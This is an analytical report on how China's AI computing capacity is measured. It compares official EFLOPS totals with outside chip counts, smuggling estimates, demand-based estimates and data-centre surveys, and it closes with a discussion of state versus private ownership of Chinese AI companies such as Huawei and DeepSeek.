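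| Outside China | Excluded, since the formula uses shipments in China | Excluded, since the count is by Chinese region |

A server in a company's own office would be in the device count but might not be in the other. Smuggled chips could be missing from both, especially if buyers assembled the servers themselves. Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as in Malaysia, is in neither count, although it helps them train models.

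Both methods measure what machines could do at full speed, although CAICT's 2025 report describes 40 to 50% of peak speed as a good result for AI training.

MIIT publishes a utilisation rate, which was 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The announcement doesn't define the rate. It may be the share of rack space that holds equipment, which was a little over 55% in 2021. If so, multiplying 2,185 EFLOPS by 71.4% would be a mistake, because empty racks contain no chips and shouldn't be in the capacity total.

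### What the monitoring system covers

A live monitoring system could eventually replace such estimates. The NDA's trial platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities, according to the agency's report on 2025. It could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS of capacity, about 7% of the national total for AI at the end of that year.

By the end of July 2026, the NDA's platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS of AI capacity, or 59% of the agency's national total. Peng Cheng Laboratory's June figure of 72% appears to use the smaller national total from March. In August the national supercomputing internet, a state-backed marketplace, joined the platform. The marketplace brings together more than 250,000 GPUs and 3.5 million processor cores, according to 钛媒体.

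About 1,000 EFLOPS therefore remained outside the NDA's system in July. The agency must get that part of its total from reports by companies and local governments, or from estimates. Local officials have some reason to report high figures, since they set themselves capacity targets.

MIIT's September announcement that coordinated monitoring covered the whole country is hard to reconcile with the NDA's 59%. MIIT may have meant that every region takes part, or have been describing its own platform. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said at the same conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether resources "can be perceived, scheduled and ultimately used", according to China Daily. Even full monitoring would show only that a centre's machines are connected and their rated capacity, unless the platform also records how much they are used.

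The gap between the two agencies' totals has also grown. In August 2025 the head of the NDA gave a total of 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). That was only 1% below MIIT's latest figure at the time. For June 2026, MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS, but the head of the National Institute of Data Development, a state research body, gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Neither body has explained the 215 EFLOPS difference, which is more than twice the AI capacity that MIIT reported at the end of 2024.

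### IDC's figures and Inspur

IDC's estimates are the main alternative to official figures that Chinese media quote. IDC reported that AI capacity grew by 74.1% in 2024, compared with 20.6% for general-purpose computing, and forecast that AI capacity would reach 1,037.3 EFLOPS in 2025.

IDC publishes these reports jointly with Inspur Information, one of China's largest makers of AI servers. A server maker benefits when customers believe that demand is growing fast. Inspur hosts IDC's *2023-2024年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025) on its website, and the report ends with advice to companies that buy and sell AI technology. IDC and Inspur's September 2026 report predicts that AI agents will greatly increase token use, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026).

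The official figure for the end of 2025, however, was 53% above IDC's forecast. IDC and Inspur also projected growth of 46% a year from 2023 to 2028, which implies about 2,800 EFLOPS in 2028, but the official count was already 2,592 in September 2026. China may have built much faster than IDC expected, or the official count may now include more equipment than IDC's.

More seriously, IDC's figures aren't an independent check on the official ones. CAICT, which belongs to MIIT, uses IDC's shipment data in its own calculations. If IDC miscounted AI servers, the error could appear in all three bodies' figures.

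### The claim of "dark" computing power

In April 2026 a South China Morning Post article, carried by The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power. It compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the combined speed of China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The official figure was more than 6,000 times higher, which puts the Chinese machines on the list at about 0.3 EFLOPS.

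The Top500 ranks computers by their results on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, while MIIT adds up theoretical peak speeds at 16 bits. The Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced systems as tensions with the United States grew. The fastest Chinese machine on the November 2025 list scored below 0.1 EFLOPS, compared with about 1.8 for El Capitan, the fastest American machine.

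The article acknowledges the difference in precision and gives an adjusted figure of roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS. It doesn't show the calculation, but dividing by 8 and by 16 gives almost the same range:

1,882 ÷ 16 ≈ 118 and 1,882 ÷ 8 ≈ 235

This adjustment alone cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 750, which is probably still too high. An A100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, but the H20 is nearly 150 times as fast, because Nvidia gave it almost no 64-bit capability. Many AI chips would be nearly useless for the kind of simulation that the Top500 test represents.

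Most of the remaining gap exists because the Top500 ranking covers mainly scientific supercomputers, and the owners of commercial AI data centres seldom enter it. A US total that included private AI data centres would also be far above the country's Top500 score. No such total exists, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways.

China may well have powerful supercomputers that it doesn't disclose, as Dongarra suggests, but the 1,882 EFLOPS figure isn't evidence of them, because Chinese statistics put supercomputing in a separate category. The capacity isn't hidden in the ordinary sense either, since a vice-minister announced it at a press conference. The comparison shows that the Top500 has become a very poor guide to how much AI computing China has.

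### Converting the total to H100s

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without the speedup from sparsity. Dividing the June 2026 total by that figure gives the equivalent number of chips:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

Using 16-bit speeds instead of the usual 8-bit ones gives the same result for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

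The conversion assumes that everyone who contributed to the total reported 16-bit peak speeds without sparsity. The official label specifies the precision but not whether the speeds assume sparsity, and a data centre might report whichever rating is highest.

| What the 2,185 EFLOPS might measure | One H100 (trillion operations per second) | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 2.2 million |
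| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit without it | 1,979 | 1.1 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 33 million |

The last row rules out FP32, since China plainly doesn't have computing power equal to 33 million H100s. It is harder to choose between the other two using only the official figures, which may mix them. Independent estimates of the number of chips in China offer a better test.

Even if the figure of 2.2 million H100-equivalents is right, China has more physical chips than that, because most of them are slower than an H100. Reaching 2,185 EFLOPS would take about 2.8 million of Huawei's 910C chips, for example. Converted to H100-equivalents in the same way, the NDA's July total is about 2.5 million and MIIT's September total is 2.6 million.

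### The missing split between state and private owners

None of the official series separates state-owned from privately owned capacity. The totals include both, so they measure the country's computing power, not the size of the public programme. A new Alibaba data centre raises the national figure just as one built by a city government does.

Officials publish breakdowns by place. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 284 data centres and 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 for AI, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Shenzhen's figure of more than 62 EFLOPS in March 2025 includes centres still under construction, so it can't simply be added to other places' figures.

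The carriers' reports come closest to showing who owns the capacity. Their combined total is about a seventh of the national total, but this isn't a reliable minimum for the state's share, because private companies may own some of the leased capacity it includes. The carriers' total also leaves out the centres that cities and provinces own.

Figures from scheduling platforms mix capacity from different owners even more. Shanghai's platform had more than 18 EFLOPS in July 2025, from the three carriers and a city-owned technology group as well as from Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime. China Mobile's national platform manages 37.6 EFLOPS, which may include machines the company doesn't own.

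Internet companies account for 53% of AI computing use, service industries for 18% and government for 9%, according to market research cited in CAICT's 2025 report. Since most large Chinese internet companies are legally private, this suggests that private firms are the main users. But they could be renting from state-owned centres, so these shares are weak evidence of who owns the chips.

The government may soon have the data to divide capacity properly by type of owner, because the codes in MIIT's interconnection plan record who owns each pool of computing. Officials could add up the totals once enough providers have registered, but they would still have to decide how to count joint projects like the Chengdu centre.

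## How outsiders estimate China's computing power

Researchers outside the Chinese government have tried to check the official capacity figures by counting chips, adding up the work that Chinese AI services do, and studying individual data centres. Most give their results in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

### Counting the chips

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, added up the AI chips that Chinese users were likely to own or rent. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

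| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings and Epoch AI's sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports, and Epoch AI's data for Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known projects and tenders |

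Smuggled chips and rented computing make up 52% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, and ChinaTalk estimated both using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researcher considered plausible, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The spread of results shows how much the total varies within those ranges, but not whether the ranges were reasonable.

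The overall range roughly matches the sums of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.8 million). The total would reach either extreme only if all four parts were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% range should be narrower.

For legal imports, US export controls determine which chips to count. Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips, and sold them until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. It then sold China the much weaker H20 until April 2025. ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of the count because the sellers are listed companies that publish accounts. The A100 is the hardest to estimate because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

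Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate how useful the H20 is for inference, or running finished models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because of their low peak speed. But a chip doing inference often spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the H20 has very fast memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that the H20 performs about as well as an H100 on some inference work. If each H20 counted as one H100, the estimate of legal imports would rise from 460,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

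In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting chips in H100-equivalents therefore gives a better estimate of how much China can train than of how many users it can serve.

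Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents made in China. ChinaTalk considers the domestic figure fairly reliable because company reports are available. That may be true for some smaller chip makers, but the Huawei numbers come from Epoch AI, which has to estimate both how many chips Huawei sold and how fast they are. Some of the other makers' figures stop in mid-2025. The count also omits companies that publish no specifications and doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

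ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, but a newer estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The extra chips would add about 195,000 H100-equivalents, though some of them were sold after ChinaTalk's count.

### Computing rented abroad

Rented computing is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing it, so the chip does not appear in Chinese customs records.

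ChinaTalk started with clusters that Chinese companies are known to use. The biggest is a project by ByteDance and the US cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba have others in Southeast Asia. Zakaria then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for unreported arrangements. None of the four major US cloud providers would say how much of its computing serves Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that providers don't publish this figure and, as far as its author knew, don't give it to the US government.

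When these estimates appeared, US rules limited the export of chips but not their remote use. The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 changes that and could reduce the rented total. Licence applications could also give US officials better data on that total.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. That is probably too pessimistic, since a developer's distance from the training site matters little. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. A reader of ChinaTalk suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

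A newer estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), from October 2026, put China's total access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of it in foreign clouds, and about 65% of the capacity to use US-designed chips. IFP wants stricter controls on cloud access. Its forecast came out before the new licence rule took effect, so the figure for foreign clouds will be too high if the rule works.

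Legal imports could also grow again. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. According to ServerNews, sellers must show that American buyers won't lose out, and Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures and let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so each 100,000 delivered would add the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to the total.

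### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate smuggling by starting from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, then guessing how many they missed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS (2025) describes these figures as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases.

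ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for chips smuggled in 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100-equivalents. The 2025 estimate is fragile, since the same simulation gave 240,000 before US prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk also counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100, although about a third of those in the CNAS model were slower A100s. Adjusting for that lowers the 2024 figure to about 103,000.

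A few weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a higher estimate of the total smuggled through 2025, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The estimate draws on evidence from both ends of the smuggling route.

On the export side, they listed cases in which chips had reportedly gone missing or gone to China. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of which comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or somewhere else.

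The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that outsiders detect between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each known diverted chip therefore represents ten chips at a detection rate of 10%, and 1.25 at a rate of 80%.

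For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters can find dealers because reselling these chips isn't illegal in China and sellers need to attract customers. But the ranges are again very wide, with 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

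The estimate from the export end had a median of 530,000, and the one from the Chinese end had a median of 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom. CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also aren't independent sources, because ChinaTalk's 2024 figure and much of Epoch AI's dealer model came from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap could also exist because countries classify goods differently and don't always agree on where a shipment came from.

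### China's share of the world's chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each major maker had sold, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending.

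The 5% is low partly because, for China, it covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. It may also count chips slightly before they are in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and that the finished machine may not run for months.

ChinaTalk counts 1.16 million H100-equivalents in legal imports and Huawei chips, or about 6% of a world total of roughly 20 million. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of China's share because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data for both types of chip. Adding the excluded chips, 200,000 from other Chinese chip makers and Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled, brings the total to about 2 million, or about 10%.

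In October 2026 Epoch AI used a different method, based on customs records, which can show where many advanced AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. It estimated that about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. China's share of the number of chips was 18%, according to Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

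The customs method doesn't require guesses about individual buyers, but it can be inaccurate because customs categories don't always separate AI servers from other machines and smugglers have good reason to mislabel their goods.

### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, ignored chip sales and asked how much computing China's AI services need. Corvino estimated that inference of all kinds, including chatbots, business software, video recommendations and surveillance, requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time. Inference chips sit idle at night and between requests, so he assumed that they work 55% of the time. He then added 128,000 chips for training:

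237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000

That would be the smallest number of chips that could do the work. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve:

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This matches the chip count almost exactly, and the two analysts didn't compare results until they had finished. But the match depends on the 20%, which comes from conversations with experts and a range common in other analyses. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible:

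| Share of all chips in use | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

A method that can give any answer between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have "confirmed" most chip counts that anyone might have proposed.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 20% is meant to be the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 559,000 already includes idle chips. Training needs about 298 million H100-hours a year, equivalent to 34,000 chips running around the clock. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives about 271,000 chips in use at any moment. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published result.

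Estimates of the computing used for inference and training are also rough. The largest item in the inference estimate is business use, at 50,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started with figures on OpenAI's largest customers, added a guess for other US companies, and assumed that Chinese demand is 40% as large. The training estimate starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Corvino raised that figure by half, suspecting that Chinese developers understate how much they use.

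ChinaTalk assumes that one H100 handles about 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, the 100 trillion tokens a day that the National Data Administration reported for the end of 2025 would need 5.2 million H100s, more than 20 times the estimate for all inference. The assumed rate is probably far too low for typical Chinese use, since chips process input text much faster than they generate output and many services run small models. But if a main input can be wrong by that much, the final figure can't serve as a strong check.

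### Lists of data centres

Researchers also try to find the data centres one by one. Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches for successive 12-day periods, used an AI model to pick out the names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The United States had about 75% of the total performance on the list and China had 15%.

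Judging by IDC's totals, the list covered about 10% of China's 16-bit computing power at the end of 2023 (42 of 417 EFLOPS) and 20% at the end of 2024 (146 of 725). The list's total for China grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's grew by 74%. Much of the list's growth may therefore have come from finding systems that already existed.

The list's coverage is worst for the big private companies. It includes 3% of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned at the end of 2024 and none of Tencent's, compared with 43% of Meta's. Chinese announcements often omit the number of chips, the model or the numerical precision, and some give one total for a whole zone of data centres. Companies also have reason to keep quiet, because the US government put several Chinese supercomputing companies and centres on its trade blacklist after they publicised their machines.

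Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and removed details that would identify those systems. Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost information or begun to serve malware, and the researchers wanted to protect their remaining sources. The precaution is reasonable, but it means readers can't check the Chinese entries.

The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's list to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters through 2030 because there was too little information. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) also had incomplete data for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which uses a list of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They warn of gaps, particularly for China, and couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects overall.

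These lists can show that particular centres exist, but their totals must be multiplied by five to ten to estimate national capacity. To choose the multiplier, researchers need a national total from another source. Pilz and colleagues took that total from IDC, whose data also feed into Chinese official estimates, so their list can't confirm the official figures.

### Satellite images, power and tenders

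Satellite images can reveal data centres whose owners say little. Cottier and Bye used them to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus in Horinger, part of Hohhot, in four steps:

1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so it probably doesn't hold AI chips, which give off a lot of heat.
2. **Estimate the power.** The type, size and number of cooling units suggest how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use. Four finished AI buildings came to 286 megawatts.
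3. **Allow for empty space.** Local reports put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%, which reduces the figure to about 216 megawatts. One building had not yet opened, which left about 170.
4. **Work out the chips.** The images can't show what is in the racks. The researchers assumed that Huawei filled them with chips it had sold about four months earlier, mostly 910Cs.

The estimate for the campus was about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so even for a single well-studied campus, the high estimate is about four times the low one.

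Researchers can also estimate a centre's power from its chips. To estimate peak power, Pilz and colleagues multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 2.03 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and finally by the centre's PUE. Their estimates track the figures that owners report very closely. But estimating computing power from electrical power requires knowing which chips a centre uses, because a building full of older, less efficient chips can use as much electricity as one with several times the computing power.

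Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The data centre company VNET runs one in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and the other is Huawei's, in Wuhu in eastern China. If all three are about the same size, together they hold roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the official national total for September 2026. Either most of China's AI computing is spread over many smaller sites, the researchers missed some large ones, or the official total is too high. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

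Procurement records can identify a chip's buyer, which satellite images can't. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. Separately, its trade data showed 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

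C4ADS (2026) says that these numbers almost certainly understate the trade. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about 2,500 times as many as C4ADS found for each half-year. The records can prove that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but not how many.

### Comparing the chip count with the official total

China's official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it uses 16-bit speeds without sparsity. To compare it with ChinaTalk's count, the chips rented abroad have to come out:

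460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000 ≈ 1.8 million

The chip count is only 13% higher than the official figure, so the official figure probably consists mostly of ratings without sparsity, although some data centres may have reported the higher ratings with sparsity. If they all had, the official figure would equal only 0.8 million H100s. Even the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to more than that, about 955,000.

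The closeness of the two totals is weaker evidence that either is accurate. ChinaTalk's range for chips inside China runs from about 1.1 to 3 million, so an official figure of 1.2 or 2.9 million would have fitted too. Several errors could also cancel out:

- **Smuggled chips.** Owners may not report them to the government. Without them, the chip count falls to 1.36 million, and the official figure is 18% higher instead of lower.
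- **Chips not yet installed.** The chip count starts from sales, while the official figure is meant to cover working data centres. With a lag of about four months, the official figure should be noticeably lower.
- **Other equipment.** Officials may count old chips, or AI hardware from small makers, that ChinaTalk left out.
- **Inflated ratings.** Local governments and companies may report more than they have, which would hide real machines missing from the count.

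For example, inflated local figures could almost exactly offset unreported smuggled chips, making the national total look right despite both errors.

By late 2026 the estimates had diverged. Without foreign clouds, IFP's October figure comes to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents inside China, while the official total for September was about 2.6 million. Part of the difference may be timing, since IFP's figure could refer to the end of the year, when the official total would reach about 3 million at its recent rate of growth. The remaining 600,000 is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, which could explain the rest of the gap if officials don't count them, but both figures are too uncertain to establish that.

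### Estimating the state's share

None of these methods can measure how much of China's computing power the state owns. Chip counts record who made the chips and how they reached China, but seldom who bought them. Epoch AI groups all buyers in mainland China together and warns that the grouping doesn't mean government ownership.

The type of chip weakly indicates whether computing power is state-funded or private. Since 2025, data centres with government support have had to use Chinese chips, so new state-funded centres should mostly fall within the Chinese-made half of the onshore count. But private companies also buy Huawei chips, and older public centres may still have Nvidia ones.

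The demand estimate includes 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military-related uses and industrial systems, or 19% of inference demand. ChinaTalk calls this the number it trusts least. The figure is also based on how the computing is used rather than who owns it, so it may include machines that a police force rents from a private cloud.

Lists of data centres are the most promising source because they can include each site's owner. Worldwide, the public sector's share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' list fell from about 60% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. American companies account for much of that change, so the figure can't be applied to China. An estimate of the public sector's share in China based on such a list would probably be too high, because local governments like to announce their new centres while ByteDance and Tencent say little about theirs. Tender records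 have a similar bias, since public institutions publish their purchases far more often than private companies do.

The evidence for how much private companies own is better. Pilz and colleagues collected public reports, which they could not verify, that ByteDance had about 310,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation at the end of 2024 and Tencent had 230,000. China had legally bought a combined total of about 1.6 million H800 and H20 chips, which belong to that generation, by April 2025. The two companies may therefore have held the equivalent of a third of those purchases, though some of their chips could be outside China.

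## Who owns Chinese AI companies, and where state investment enters

A complete list of China's AI chips and their owners would not show how much of the computing power the state owns, because the owner would usually be a company with several shareholders, some of them funds that mix public and private money.

### How to read a Chinese company's ownership

Chinese companies register their shareholders with the market regulator, and commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha republish the records. Each entry names only the direct shareholders. To trace ownership further, a researcher looks up each shareholder's own shareholders until the chain reaches a person, a government body or a foreign company.

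Multiplying the percentages along the chain gives the top owner's economic interest, or share of the profits. Control depends on who makes the decisions at each level. Suppose a city owns 60% of an investment company, which owns 51% of a technology group, which owns 30% of a start-up. The city's economic interest in the start-up is 60% × 51% × 30%, or about 9%, but it can decide how the group votes its entire 30% stake.

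Limited partnerships separate money from control even further. The limited partners supply the capital, while a general partner, who may supply almost none, runs the partnership. DeepSeek used this form for its outside investors. Hangzhou Chengce, which manages the partnership for DeepSeek's second funding round, holds 0.0001% of the partnership's capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce.

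The amounts in the registry can also be misleading. The same partnership's stake in DeepSeek is listed there as 3.44 million yuan of registered capital, although its investors reportedly paid more than 100 billion yuan. A company can register a nominal sum as capital and record the rest of the price as a reserve.

Many large internet companies add an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, because their founders want foreign investors and China restricts foreign ownership of some online and telecom businesses. Since the holding company can't own the licensed Chinese business, its Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with the business and its registered owners. A service agreement transfers the profits to the subsidiary, a power of attorney transfers the voting rights, and an option lets the subsidiary buy the shares if the law ever allows it. Lawyers call the licensed business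 a variable interest entity. Foreign shareholders own part of the offshore company but have only a contractual claim on the business in China, whose registered owners may be a few individuals. DeepSeek's investors include a company that the travel group Ctrip controls through such contracts.

The registry also has gaps. It shows only the founding shareholders of joint-stock companies, the legal form that firms adopt before listing. Since November 2024 companies have had to report who ultimately owns or controls them to a central bank database, but the public can't search it. Several data services, including Qichacha and the financial-data company Wind, have also cut back what users outside mainland China can see. Researchers abroad therefore often depend on Chinese journalists who report registry changes, as they did for DeepSeek.

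### The dispute over Huawei

The parent company of Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, has two registered shareholders. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1%, and the parent company's trade union committee holds the rest. Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees.

Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke challenged that description in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019). They argued that employees hold only "virtual" shares, contracts that pay them part of the profits. Employees can't sell these shares to outsiders and normally give them up when they leave, so the union is the legal owner. Chinese unions answer to higher-level unions and ultimately to a national federation under the Communist Party, and members have no personal claim on a union's assets. Balding and Clarke concluded that if Huawei's union works as Chinese unions generally do, Huawei is effectively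 state-owned.

Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of Huawei's board, replied that the union was only a legal vehicle. Chinese law limits a company of Huawei's type to 50 shareholders, but nearly 97,000 employees held shares at the end of 2018. According to Huawei, these employees elect a commission of 115 representatives, which elects the board, and the union has no part in running the business.

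Balding and Clarke are convincing about the employees' legal position, and Huawei partly concedes the point by calling the union a vehicle. Their conclusion about the state is weaker because it is conditional, and they argued from the general law on unions without citing a case in which a higher-level union chose Huawei's directors or took its profits. Employee ownership is also weaker than Huawei suggests, since Ren can veto some decisions and dissatisfied employees can't sell to an outside buyer. Most likely Ren and the senior managers control the company, and neither the employees nor the state owns it in the ordinary sense.

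Whether Huawei is state-owned affects the classification of a good deal of China's computing infrastructure. If it were, its Hohhot campus would be a state data centre, and the city computing centre in Chengdu would have three state founders instead of two.

### What registration data show

In *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (2020), the economists Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Song and Xin Wang used registration records on the owners of all Chinese firms to study state ties across the economy. They counted a private owner as "connected" if it had a joint venture with a state-owned firm, or with another private owner who had such ties.

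The largest private owners tended to have direct ties to state firms, the next largest had indirect ties, and the smallest had none. The share of registered capital held by owners with direct or indirect ties rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. State firms had invested in more joint ventures with private owners, who had in turn invested with smaller private owners.

A joint venture is usually a separate company, so investing in one doesn't give the state a share of the private owner's main business. Registered capital is also a poor guide to value, as the DeepSeek partnership shows. But the study still suggests that having a state partner is weak evidence of state control, because so many large private owners have one.

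Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes a similar analysis of venture capital. The researchers started with 1,863 government funds, which draw mainly on tax revenue, land sales, and contributions from state-owned companies and banks. These funds often invest in other funds, so a list of a start-up's direct shareholders can easily miss state investment. The researchers followed the money through 6,514 intermediate funds until they could link more than 90% of it to specific firms. They also identified over 9,000 AI firms by searching for keywords in business registrations, a method that will include some firms that merely list AI among their activities.

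### The routes from the state to an AI company

*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes four main channels for state money: national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds.

The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which the NDRC helped set up, now has three regional branches, covering the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. Each is worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025).

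Cities invest both directly and through other funds. Shanghai has a 10 billion yuan fund for industries of the future that runs for 15 years and uses only government money. It invests directly in large strategic projects and also backs smaller funds, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025).

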